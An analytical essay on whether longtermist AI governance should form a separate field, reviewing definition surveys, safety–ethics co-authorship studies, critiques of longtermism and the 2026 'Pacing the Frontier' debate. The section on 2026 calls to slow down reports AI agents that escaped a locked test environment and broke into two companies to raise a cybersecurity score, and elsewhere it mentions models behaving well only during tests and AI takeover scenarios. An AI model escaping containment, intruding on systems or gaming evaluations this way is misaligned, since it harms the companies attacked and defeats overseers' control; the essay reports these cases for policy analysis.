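The definition of AI might also steer attention towards the future or the present. The evidence comes from *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019), which sorted definitions into those that compare AI to human thought or behaviour and those based on how well a system reasons or achieves its goals.

Krafft and colleagues invited 98 AI researchers to define AI, but only 18 did. About 72% of their definitions were about reasoning or achieving goals. In another survey, Krafft and colleagues asked 86 researchers to choose between ready-made definitions, and 65% chose one of this kind. They then examined 40 policy documents and found that 57% of the definitions in them compared AI to humans. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the documents' definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' own.

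Krafft and colleagues used documents instead of surveying policymakers, who were harder to reach. Companies and campaign groups had written some of these documents, although people often summarise the finding as a difference between researchers and policymakers. Of the 40 documents, 15 made recommendations about AI without defining it, which is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone drafting a law.

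Krafft and colleagues warn that comparing AI to humans, besides drawing attention to future threats, could make regulators overlook existing systems. In their survey, 80% of researchers agreed that software for reading licence plates was AI, but an official looking for a humanlike machine might not count it. The study didn't test this effect. Testing it would require giving officials different definitions and comparing their decisions. The argument has also weakened since 2019. Today's leading models write, reason and hold conversations, so a definition based on likeness to humans now includes some of the most widely used software in the world. Such a definition could still leave out simpler systems, such as a program that scores benefit claims.

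### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used co-authorship to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. About 45% of these papers contained only safety keywords ("pure safety"), 46% contained only ethics keywords ("pure ethics") and 9.5% contained both ("mixed").

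They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking those who had written a paper together. Overall, 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. The share was 73.5% for links involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher.

These percentages imply that about 83 of every 100 links joined researchers in the same field (47 in safety and 36 in ethics), while 17 crossed between the fields. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 51 links in 100 would have stayed within one field, so the separation is fairly strong.

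However, the three percentages fit together exactly if the network contains only safety and ethics researchers, with no mixed authors. By Roytburg and Miller's count, 51% of authors with at least two papers were mixed, meaning they had published something related to both fields. The calculation probably either left these people out or assigned them to one side. Either way, 83.1% overstates how divided the whole group is.

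Roytburg and Miller found that 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between AI safety and AI ethics passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, and they conclude that contact between the fields is fragile. But when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, as in many sciences. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs of authors from different fields were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random.

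Roytburg and Miller believe that the division also affects policy, and say that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias and fairness. However, the 2025 edition they cite did cover bias. The network also shows only who writes together, so it would not capture a safety researcher who reads ethics papers every week but never writes one with an ethicist.

Some of the distance may be personal. Campos and Schiff describe resentment over who supported whom. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over the dangers of AI, some ethics researchers asked why he had not reacted similarly when Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after a dispute over her paper on the problems of large language models.

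### What safety researchers write about

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, checked the common assumption that AI safety is mainly about extinction against the published research. They searched two large academic databases and followed references from 11 influential works. After screening, they kept 383 papers and sorted them into eight types of risk.

The most common type was "noise and outliers", which includes image classifiers that fail on blurred photographs. The least common was "undesirable behavior", under which papers on existential risk are discussed. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, reports that a very small fraction of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical techniques.

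The search method partly explains this result. Its terms included words beginning with "robust", which also appear in ordinary engineering research on unreliable data. The search ended on 1 November 2023, and it covered mainly peer-reviewed work, so it left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. The review is good evidence that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but weaker evidence about the priorities of people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

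A larger study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers with those of 1,780 safety papers, many of them from AI companies and research institutes. Only the ethics papers dealt much with topics such as people's inability to appeal automated decisions, and only the safety papers dealt much with topics such as AI that improves itself. Both groups wrote about unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can interpret and inadequate governance, though often for different reasons. On governance, the ethics papers focused mostly on who is liable for harm, and the safety papers on whether systems work reliably.

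The two sets of papers have become more alike over time, mostly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. This might mean the fields' interests are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound the same.

These studies compare safety research with ethics research. None of them measures the division between longtermist and other AI governance, and many people in governance do neither safety nor ethics research. Roytburg and Miller's network would leave out a lawyer who writes about export controls but never publishes at a machine learning conference. The 2026 study includes papers from GovAI and from the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre known for work on longtermism, but it counts them all as safety research. A GovAI paper about liability could count as safety research even if its author cared only about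 the present.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it is an oversimplification to think that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism. Their data cannot show how many are, because researchers seldom state their moral views in abstracts.

### What nobody has measured

The most important missing figure is the number of longtermists in AI governance. Clarke guessed about 60 in 2022, and no survey of the field seems to have measured it since.

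Surveys of people's worries don't show whether those people are longtermists. A longtermist who thinks extinction is unlikely might worry more about something else, and a parent with no interest in the far future might worry most about extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the AI researchers it surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, but its respondents were AI researchers in general, not governance specialists.

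*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, and the centralisation of power, at 23.5%. But the question covered only harm between 2025 and 2030, so it could not distinguish experts who focus on the near term from those who focus on the very long term.

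No one has measured whether longtermist views change people's policy advice either. Longtermists may also expect AI to advance faster or be more dangerous than their colleagues do, and those forecasts could explain any difference in their advice. To separate the effects of values from those of forecasts, researchers would need to give both groups the same forecast and budget, then ask them to choose between specific policies. The choices should include some on which the groups ought to disagree if the motive matters, such as refuges for a few survivors or a long delay to AI development. If both groups still made similar choices, knowing whether advisers were longtermists would do little to help a government predict their advice.

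## Should longtermist AI governance be a separate school?

Funders, universities and ministries have to decide whether to treat longtermist AI governance as a separate field, even without good evidence that longtermist motives change the advice people give. People who want to treat it as separate might mean any of three things.

One option is a separate name. Researchers who work on AI governance for the sake of the far future would call their subject "longtermist AI governance", and their colleagues would not have to use that name for their own work.

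Another is separate institutions and funding, meaning research centres, fellowships and grant programmes that exist to serve longtermist aims.

The last option is a single field in which authors state when their conclusions depend on a view about the far future, much as medical researchers declare payments from drug companies.

Someone can support one of these and oppose the others. Open Philanthropy's grants, for example, had a longtermist purpose, but the field stayed mixed.

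### The case for separation

People with different moral premises sometimes favor different projects. A panel that counts only present lives will probably reject a refuge for catastrophe survivors, however well designed, whereas a longtermist funder could compare it with other ways of protecting the far future. This is a good argument for some separate funding, but not much, because most of what longtermists want from governments also passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

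Separation could also make premises easier to challenge. Suppose an institute tells a finance ministry that lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth $1 trillion. Almost all of that value may come from people who do not exist yet, but an official who sees only the final figure would not know that. If the report were labelled "longtermist", the official would at least have a reason to ask where the value comes from.

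Finally, a separate name would avoid attributing longtermist commitments to people who do not share them. A lawyer who writes about export controls may have no opinion about the distant future, and should not have to defend longtermism whenever a newspaper criticises it.

### Does longtermism already shape the whole field?

Several critics believe that longtermists have influenced AI governance far beyond their own circle. In "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community", whose members share moral convictions and ways of deciding what is true. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions reinforce one another. Members take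 jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they continue to influence the debate.

When members of a close network agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. If ten people expect AGI by 2030 and all of them learned forecasting on the same forum, a minister who consults them hears something closer to two independent opinions than to ten. Belonging to a close network does not make them wrong, since climate scientists also train together, cite one another and advise governments.

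In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the more sweeping claim that the ambition to build AGI came from a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics. On this account, longtermism is part of both the tradition that started the race to build AGI and the one that warns about it.

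This history may explain why some people took up the subject, but it cannot show whether powerful AI is dangerous. The bundle also includes people with opposing goals, since some effective altruists work for companies building AGI and others want governments to stop those companies.

Gebru and Torres urge researchers to give up on AGI and build systems for well-defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit from the tradition they criticise, gives similar advice. Its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers have good reason to believe they can continue without risking a catastrophe.

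Loi and colleagues accept the moral claim that future people matter. They object to the calculations that often go with it, in which even a 1% chance of affecting countless future generations outweighs anything that happens only to people alive now. They also object that these calculations rely on experts' guesses about unprecedented events as if they were measured frequencies. And they suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with long causal chains. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, which could make countries worse at cooperating and so leave them unable to deal with an existential threat.

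One reply is that nobody can avoid guessing about unprecedented events. A regulator who ignores a risk because its probability is unknown acts as if that probability were very low. Another is that some existential risk researchers already study long causal chains, as Kasirzadeh does in her work on accumulative risk.

The complaint about overwhelming numbers applies to strong longtermism, but much less to the weak version or to longtermists who follow Shulman and Thornley in accepting cost-benefit analysis. Loi and colleagues also object that no sum of benefits to other people can justify violating someone's basic rights, and this objection applies to cost-benefit analysis too. A government could use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to defend constant surveillance of every biologist, if the surveillance prevented enough deaths from engineered pandemics within ten years. This is a real moral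 disagreement between people who add up benefits and people who put rights first, and longtermists can belong to either group.

Loi and colleagues also consider distant risks convenient for AI companies, because worrying about them does not threaten current business models. This claim was more plausible in 2025 than it is now. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January and paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). These steps could cost Anthropic revenue, but its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors may not have expected it to lose much.

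*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), published by the Brussels think tank CEPS, makes some of the same objections more harshly. It says that longtermists want a discount rate of zero and recognise only one priority, human survival. It adds that they overlook climate change and pandemics, which AI might help to prevent, and forget that people also need education, good jobs and healthy ecosystems.

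Some of this criticism is unfair. Longtermists accept discounting for the chance that an effect never happens, which is one of CEPS's reasons for discounting. They also worry about engineered pandemics and about permanent dictatorships that kill no one. But CEPS is right that anyone with a single overriding priority cannot sensibly weigh it against other goals.

CEPS also claims that longtermists want "the opposite of an AI Act". But the Future of Life Institute, which Loi and colleagues name as influential in AI policy, lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose AI.

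The most useful version of the criticism concerns the choice of scenarios. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) argues that accounts of AI risk contain assumptions that can narrow the options policymakers consider. Officials might fund an emergency shutdown system and neglect slower dangers if they imagine a sudden takeover, or never prepare for an emergency if they imagine only biased software. Separate institutions would probably make this worse, because people who worked only with longtermists would hear fewer objections to their assumptions.

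### The case for one field

Dafoe thinks it is unhelpful, and often wrong, to describe approaches to AI as in conflict. The research and policy needed for different risks overlap a lot, and a missing part of one solution may turn up in a completely different discipline. He therefore wants the field to welcome people with varied motives.

Dafoe's precedent is the technical study of AGI safety. Researchers in that field began with thought experiments about superintelligence, then added experiments on existing systems and looked for methods that would still work on stronger ones. He recommends the same approach to policy, which he calls "scalable governance".

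The same law protecting whistleblowers might protect an engineer who reveals this year that a welfare agency's software rejects valid claims, and one who reveals in ten years that a chief executive has given a military AI system a secret loyalty to the company. Dafoe points out that societies have never fully solved the problem of controlling corporations, armies and political parties, and he expects this problem to become entangled with that of controlling AI.

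However, some good policies do not scale. The statistical skills that auditors use to find bias in hiring software would be little help in finding a model that behaves well only during tests. Early rules can also become hard to change, so one approach in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, "adaptation-enabling", prioritizes keeping new institutions flexible. If funders supported only scalable work, they would neglect projects that help only in the present and projects, such as refuges, that help only in an extreme case.

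Maas's account of the field is similarly inclusive. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes people with many different motivations, concerns and hopes who all believe AI is increasingly important to society. Many of them consider shaping advanced AI's effects a top global priority. Someone could believe that because of what AI might do in the next twenty years, without considering later centuries.

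### Agreement without a shared theory

People can support the same law without agreeing on the best reason for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement". One of his examples is the protection of endangered species, which some people support because they believe humans have obligations to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because they hope an obscure plant will provide a new medicine.

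In "Bridging the Gap" (2021), Charlotte Stix and Maas apply the idea to AI policy. They propose that people with near-term and long-term concerns cooperate on selected projects that benefit both groups, and otherwise keep their own views.

People can support the same AI policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose a government proposes requiring AI companies to protect the weights of their strongest models against theft. An intelligence officer supports the rule because a rival state might steal a model. An investor wants to protect the company's property. A campaigner against fraud worries that criminals would remove the model's safeguards and use it to impersonate people's relatives. A longtermist fears that someone would use it to design a pathogen that could wipe out humanity.

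They would start to disagree when the government decided how much security to require. Keeping out ordinary criminals is fairly cheap, but keeping out a foreign intelligence service might slow all of a company's research. The investor might object to that level of security, while the officer and the longtermist would probably insist on it.

New cases could also divide the investor and the longtermist, because their agreement on theft didn't cover voluntary release. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an older model so that outside researchers can study it. Nobody is stealing the weights, so the officials who apply the rule have to ask what the rule was for. The investor may be happy to let the company decide, while the longtermist may want to stop it.

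Finally, a supporter's reason may disappear. If better vaccines made engineered pathogens far less dangerous, the longtermist might prefer to spend the money elsewhere and stop supporting the rule. These agreements therefore work best for specific measures that cost little and need little interpretation. They are a much weaker basis for a whole budget, because setting one requires people to rank their reasons.

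### Do people disagree about facts or values?

A separate longtermist school would make most sense if the field were divided mainly by motive. One way to check is to look at what the competing strategies disagree about. Maas lists 14 named perspectives and leaves a fifteenth place for one that nobody has thought of yet. The table shows seven of the 14, with a rough judgement of what each dispute is about.

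| Perspective | What supporters want | What the dispute is mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Pivotal engineering | Align the first AGI at the only attempt, then use it against unsafe systems | Fact: will there be only one chance? |
| Prosaic engineering | Improve safety methods on existing systems and spread them | Fact: will these methods work on stronger systems? |
| Partisan | Help one developer to win the race | Both: who would be careful, and whose values are good? |
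| Coalitional | Build advanced AI in a joint programme and share the benefits | Mostly fact: would rivals cooperate? |
| Containing | Delay advanced AI or never build it | Both: can governments enforce this, and which benefits should people give up? |
| Skeptical | Wait and see | Both: is transformative AI possible, and should long-term effects take priority? |
| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks first | Mostly fact: which risks are more certain, and which can people reduce? |

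Only the skeptical perspective involves explicit disagreement about the moral importance of the long term. Longtermists could support almost any of the others, so a longtermist school might include both people who want to help one company build AGI first and people who want nobody to build it.

Maas's provisional plan would change with the facts, even though his values would stay the same. By default, he prefers a mixture of several perspectives. If AGI were extremely close and the chances of aligning it were reasonably good, he would switch to rules written for future systems and to pivotal engineering. If alignment were very unlikely to succeed, he would switch to containing.

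A commenter on the forum agreed with ten of the perspectives and thought people should pursue more or less all of them. Maas replied that they can be combined, but that some would interfere with each other. One tactical dispute is over whether to talk openly to policymakers about AGI. Someone who wants rules for AGI now would do so, while some people who are building networks or setting precedents would avoid the subject.

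Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, reached a similar result. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, compares nine views of how the world could get through the transition to powerful AI. The views differ over how involved governments should be, how far to centralise development and how rival countries should deal with each other. The paper calls the underlying disagreements "empirical uncertainties", such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power.

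They also look for policies that make sense under many of the visions. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, which is why such different people can support the rule about stolen weights. Increasing America's lead over China is useful under fewer of them, because some depend on preserving a balance of power between countries.

But both lists leave out many moral disagreements from the start. Maas drew the assumptions that separate the perspectives from what he calls strategic parameters. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* quotes him defining these as "features of the world", which leaves little room for differences in values. Delaney and colleagues chose visions that address three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war and the concentration of power. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory* notes that they rate each vision on those risks and on feasibility. The ratings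 don't cover discrimination or workers' pay, which may matter most to some people.

Values also affect the choice between visions, even if everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a government-run project would halve the risk of an AI takeover but double the risk that a small group seizes power. People would have to decide how bad a dictatorship is compared with extinction. Someone who counts only people alive now might much prefer living under a dictator to dying. A longtermist might consider the two almost equally bad if the dictatorship would last forever.

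So the two lists are good evidence that people with similar fears disagree mostly about facts, but we can learn little from them about how much those people differ from critics such as Loi and colleagues.

### The 2026 calls to slow down

Recent calls to slow AI development are a more direct test, because a longtermist could easily have justified them by the size of the future. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the break-in shook even Sam Altman, who said that society might need time to "harden" against AI's new capabilities.

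A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not ask for any slowdown yet.

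In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz reproduces the full letter with its 1,224 signatures. The letter's main arguments are that companies may soon automate AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it; that society may then need time to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight; and that competition discourages any single company or country from slowing down. The letter expresses hope for "a dramatically better future", but it does not mention future generations, and its argument would be just as strong for someone who cared only about the next ten years.

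The signatories' own statements are similar. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people have to coordinate "to survive". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, worried that safety work may not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks. An OpenAI employee who posts as viemccoy came closest to talking about the far future, imagining people and many superintelligences sharing a galaxy. But viemccoy also described the present as an unusually good time to coordinate, and that argument doesn't depend on how many people will live later.

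We cannot tell from these statements how many signatories are longtermists. People who want signatures have good reason to leave out a controversial moral theory, and Mowshowitz praises the organisers for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. The letter is therefore an example, apparently a deliberate one, of an incompletely theorized agreement.

Nate Soares of MIRI objected to this ambiguity. He suspected that "emerging risks" would make ordinary readers think of models that hack companies, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought that was the right choice. The ambiguity probably won signatures, but a government could claim to have done what the letter asked by building only what ordinary readers had in mind, such as better testing environments.

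In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and signed the letter, gave two main reasons for slowing down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that in 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

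His hopes are just as near-term. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He expects that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability levels would let researchers greatly reduce the danger.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the general pace of frontier development. Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. None of his reasons in either essay for slowing down, or for not stopping, depends on the far future, so both a longtermist and someone who only wanted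 to protect the internet and cure cancer could accept them all.

### What supporters and critics of slowing down disagree about

Some people support slower AI development for reasons that longtermists might find odd. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) sums up its case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", meaning that careful development is the quickest way to get more powerful AI.

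Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, and also wants regulation. But he does not want AI companies to regulate themselves, or Amodei to have so much power over the process. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it down, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This disagreement is about trust and legitimate authority, so neither better forecasts nor agreement about future generations would settle it.

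Others object that Amodei's plan is too weak. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and says the driver should stop the car.

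The numbers support his complaint about the 14 days. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. If Anthropic waited 14 days each time, the waits would total 84 days. Parekh reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would total 12 to 18 months and might provide the extra year Amodei hopes for. Both totals are upper limits, since a company could continue its research with older models during each wait.

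Whether even 18 months would be enough depends mostly on how hard it is to align superintelligent AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that countries would probably have to slow down together. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei expects the right choices to make the risks very small, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

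Motive begins to matter when the proposed delay is much longer. Barnett and Scher want the world to build and then use an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI. They warn that learning how to continue safely might take decades. They argue that the off switch would be useful even to people who are not worried about alignment, because governments could also use it against terrorism and other security threats. That argument does not extend to a halt that lasts for decades.

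Bostrom's simple model, with its 2.5% yearly death rate and its life expectancy of 1,400 years after success, shows why. After a 20-year halt, about 60% of the people alive today would still be living. Even if the halt removed *all* the risk from superintelligence, their average life expectancy at the start, including about 16 years lived during the halt, would be

0.603 × 1,400 + 16 ≈ 860 years.

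Launching immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone gives an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so people alive today benefit from the halt only if *x* is above about 39%.

Soares says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. At 90%, launching immediately gives people alive today only 140 years, so the halt is far better for them. At 20%, launching immediately gives them 1,120 years, and they do better without the halt. A longtermist would probably support the halt in both cases.

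So motive could decide the question for people who estimate the risk at 20%, but not for those who estimate it at 90%. Barnett and Scher are in the second group. They expect AI to surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s, and consider loss of control, probably followed by extinction, the default result. On those assumptions, people can support a halt without caring about the far future.

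The calculation also depends on Bostrom's very optimistic estimate of how long people would live if all went well. Someone who expects much less from AI would expect to lose less by waiting, and could support the halt even at a lower risk of AI catastrophe. Longtermists might also disagree with each other. Barnett and Scher rate the risks of misuse, war and loss of control as low under a halt, but the risk of harmful lock-in as medium. A longtermist who fears a permanent world dictatorship might hesitate to create institutions that could enforce a worldwide ban for decades.

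### Disclosing premises

These cases favour disclosure over a separate school, provided that authors disclose their premises and not their private beliefs. A report that recommends a 20-year halt should state its estimate of the risk, whose lives it counts, and whether it would still recommend the halt if it counted only people alive now. Readers who disagree can then substitute their own numbers. The letter's request for tools to slow AI down would need no such statement, because it doesn't rely on claims about future generations.

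Asking researchers to declare whether they are longtermists would achieve much less. Nobody could check their answers, and opponents could use them to dismiss sound arguments. The answers would also be a poor guide to researchers' conclusions, since a longtermist and a parent who both put the risk from AI at 90% would give similar advice about halting AI development.

A separate name suits research that makes sense only if the far future matters a great deal, such as comparing a small chance of extinction with a larger chance of a dictatorship that lasts a million years. Separate funding suits the few projects, such as refuges, that other funders have little reason to support. Neither requires separate institutions for work on testing, security or reporting rules, where longtermists need the knowledge of engineers and lawyers who do not share their philosophy.

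The same standard of disclosure should apply to financial interests. Amodei's proposals would affect the company he runs and its main competitors. Karpf's objection is based on that interest, and it would be just as strong if Amodei had never thought about future generations.
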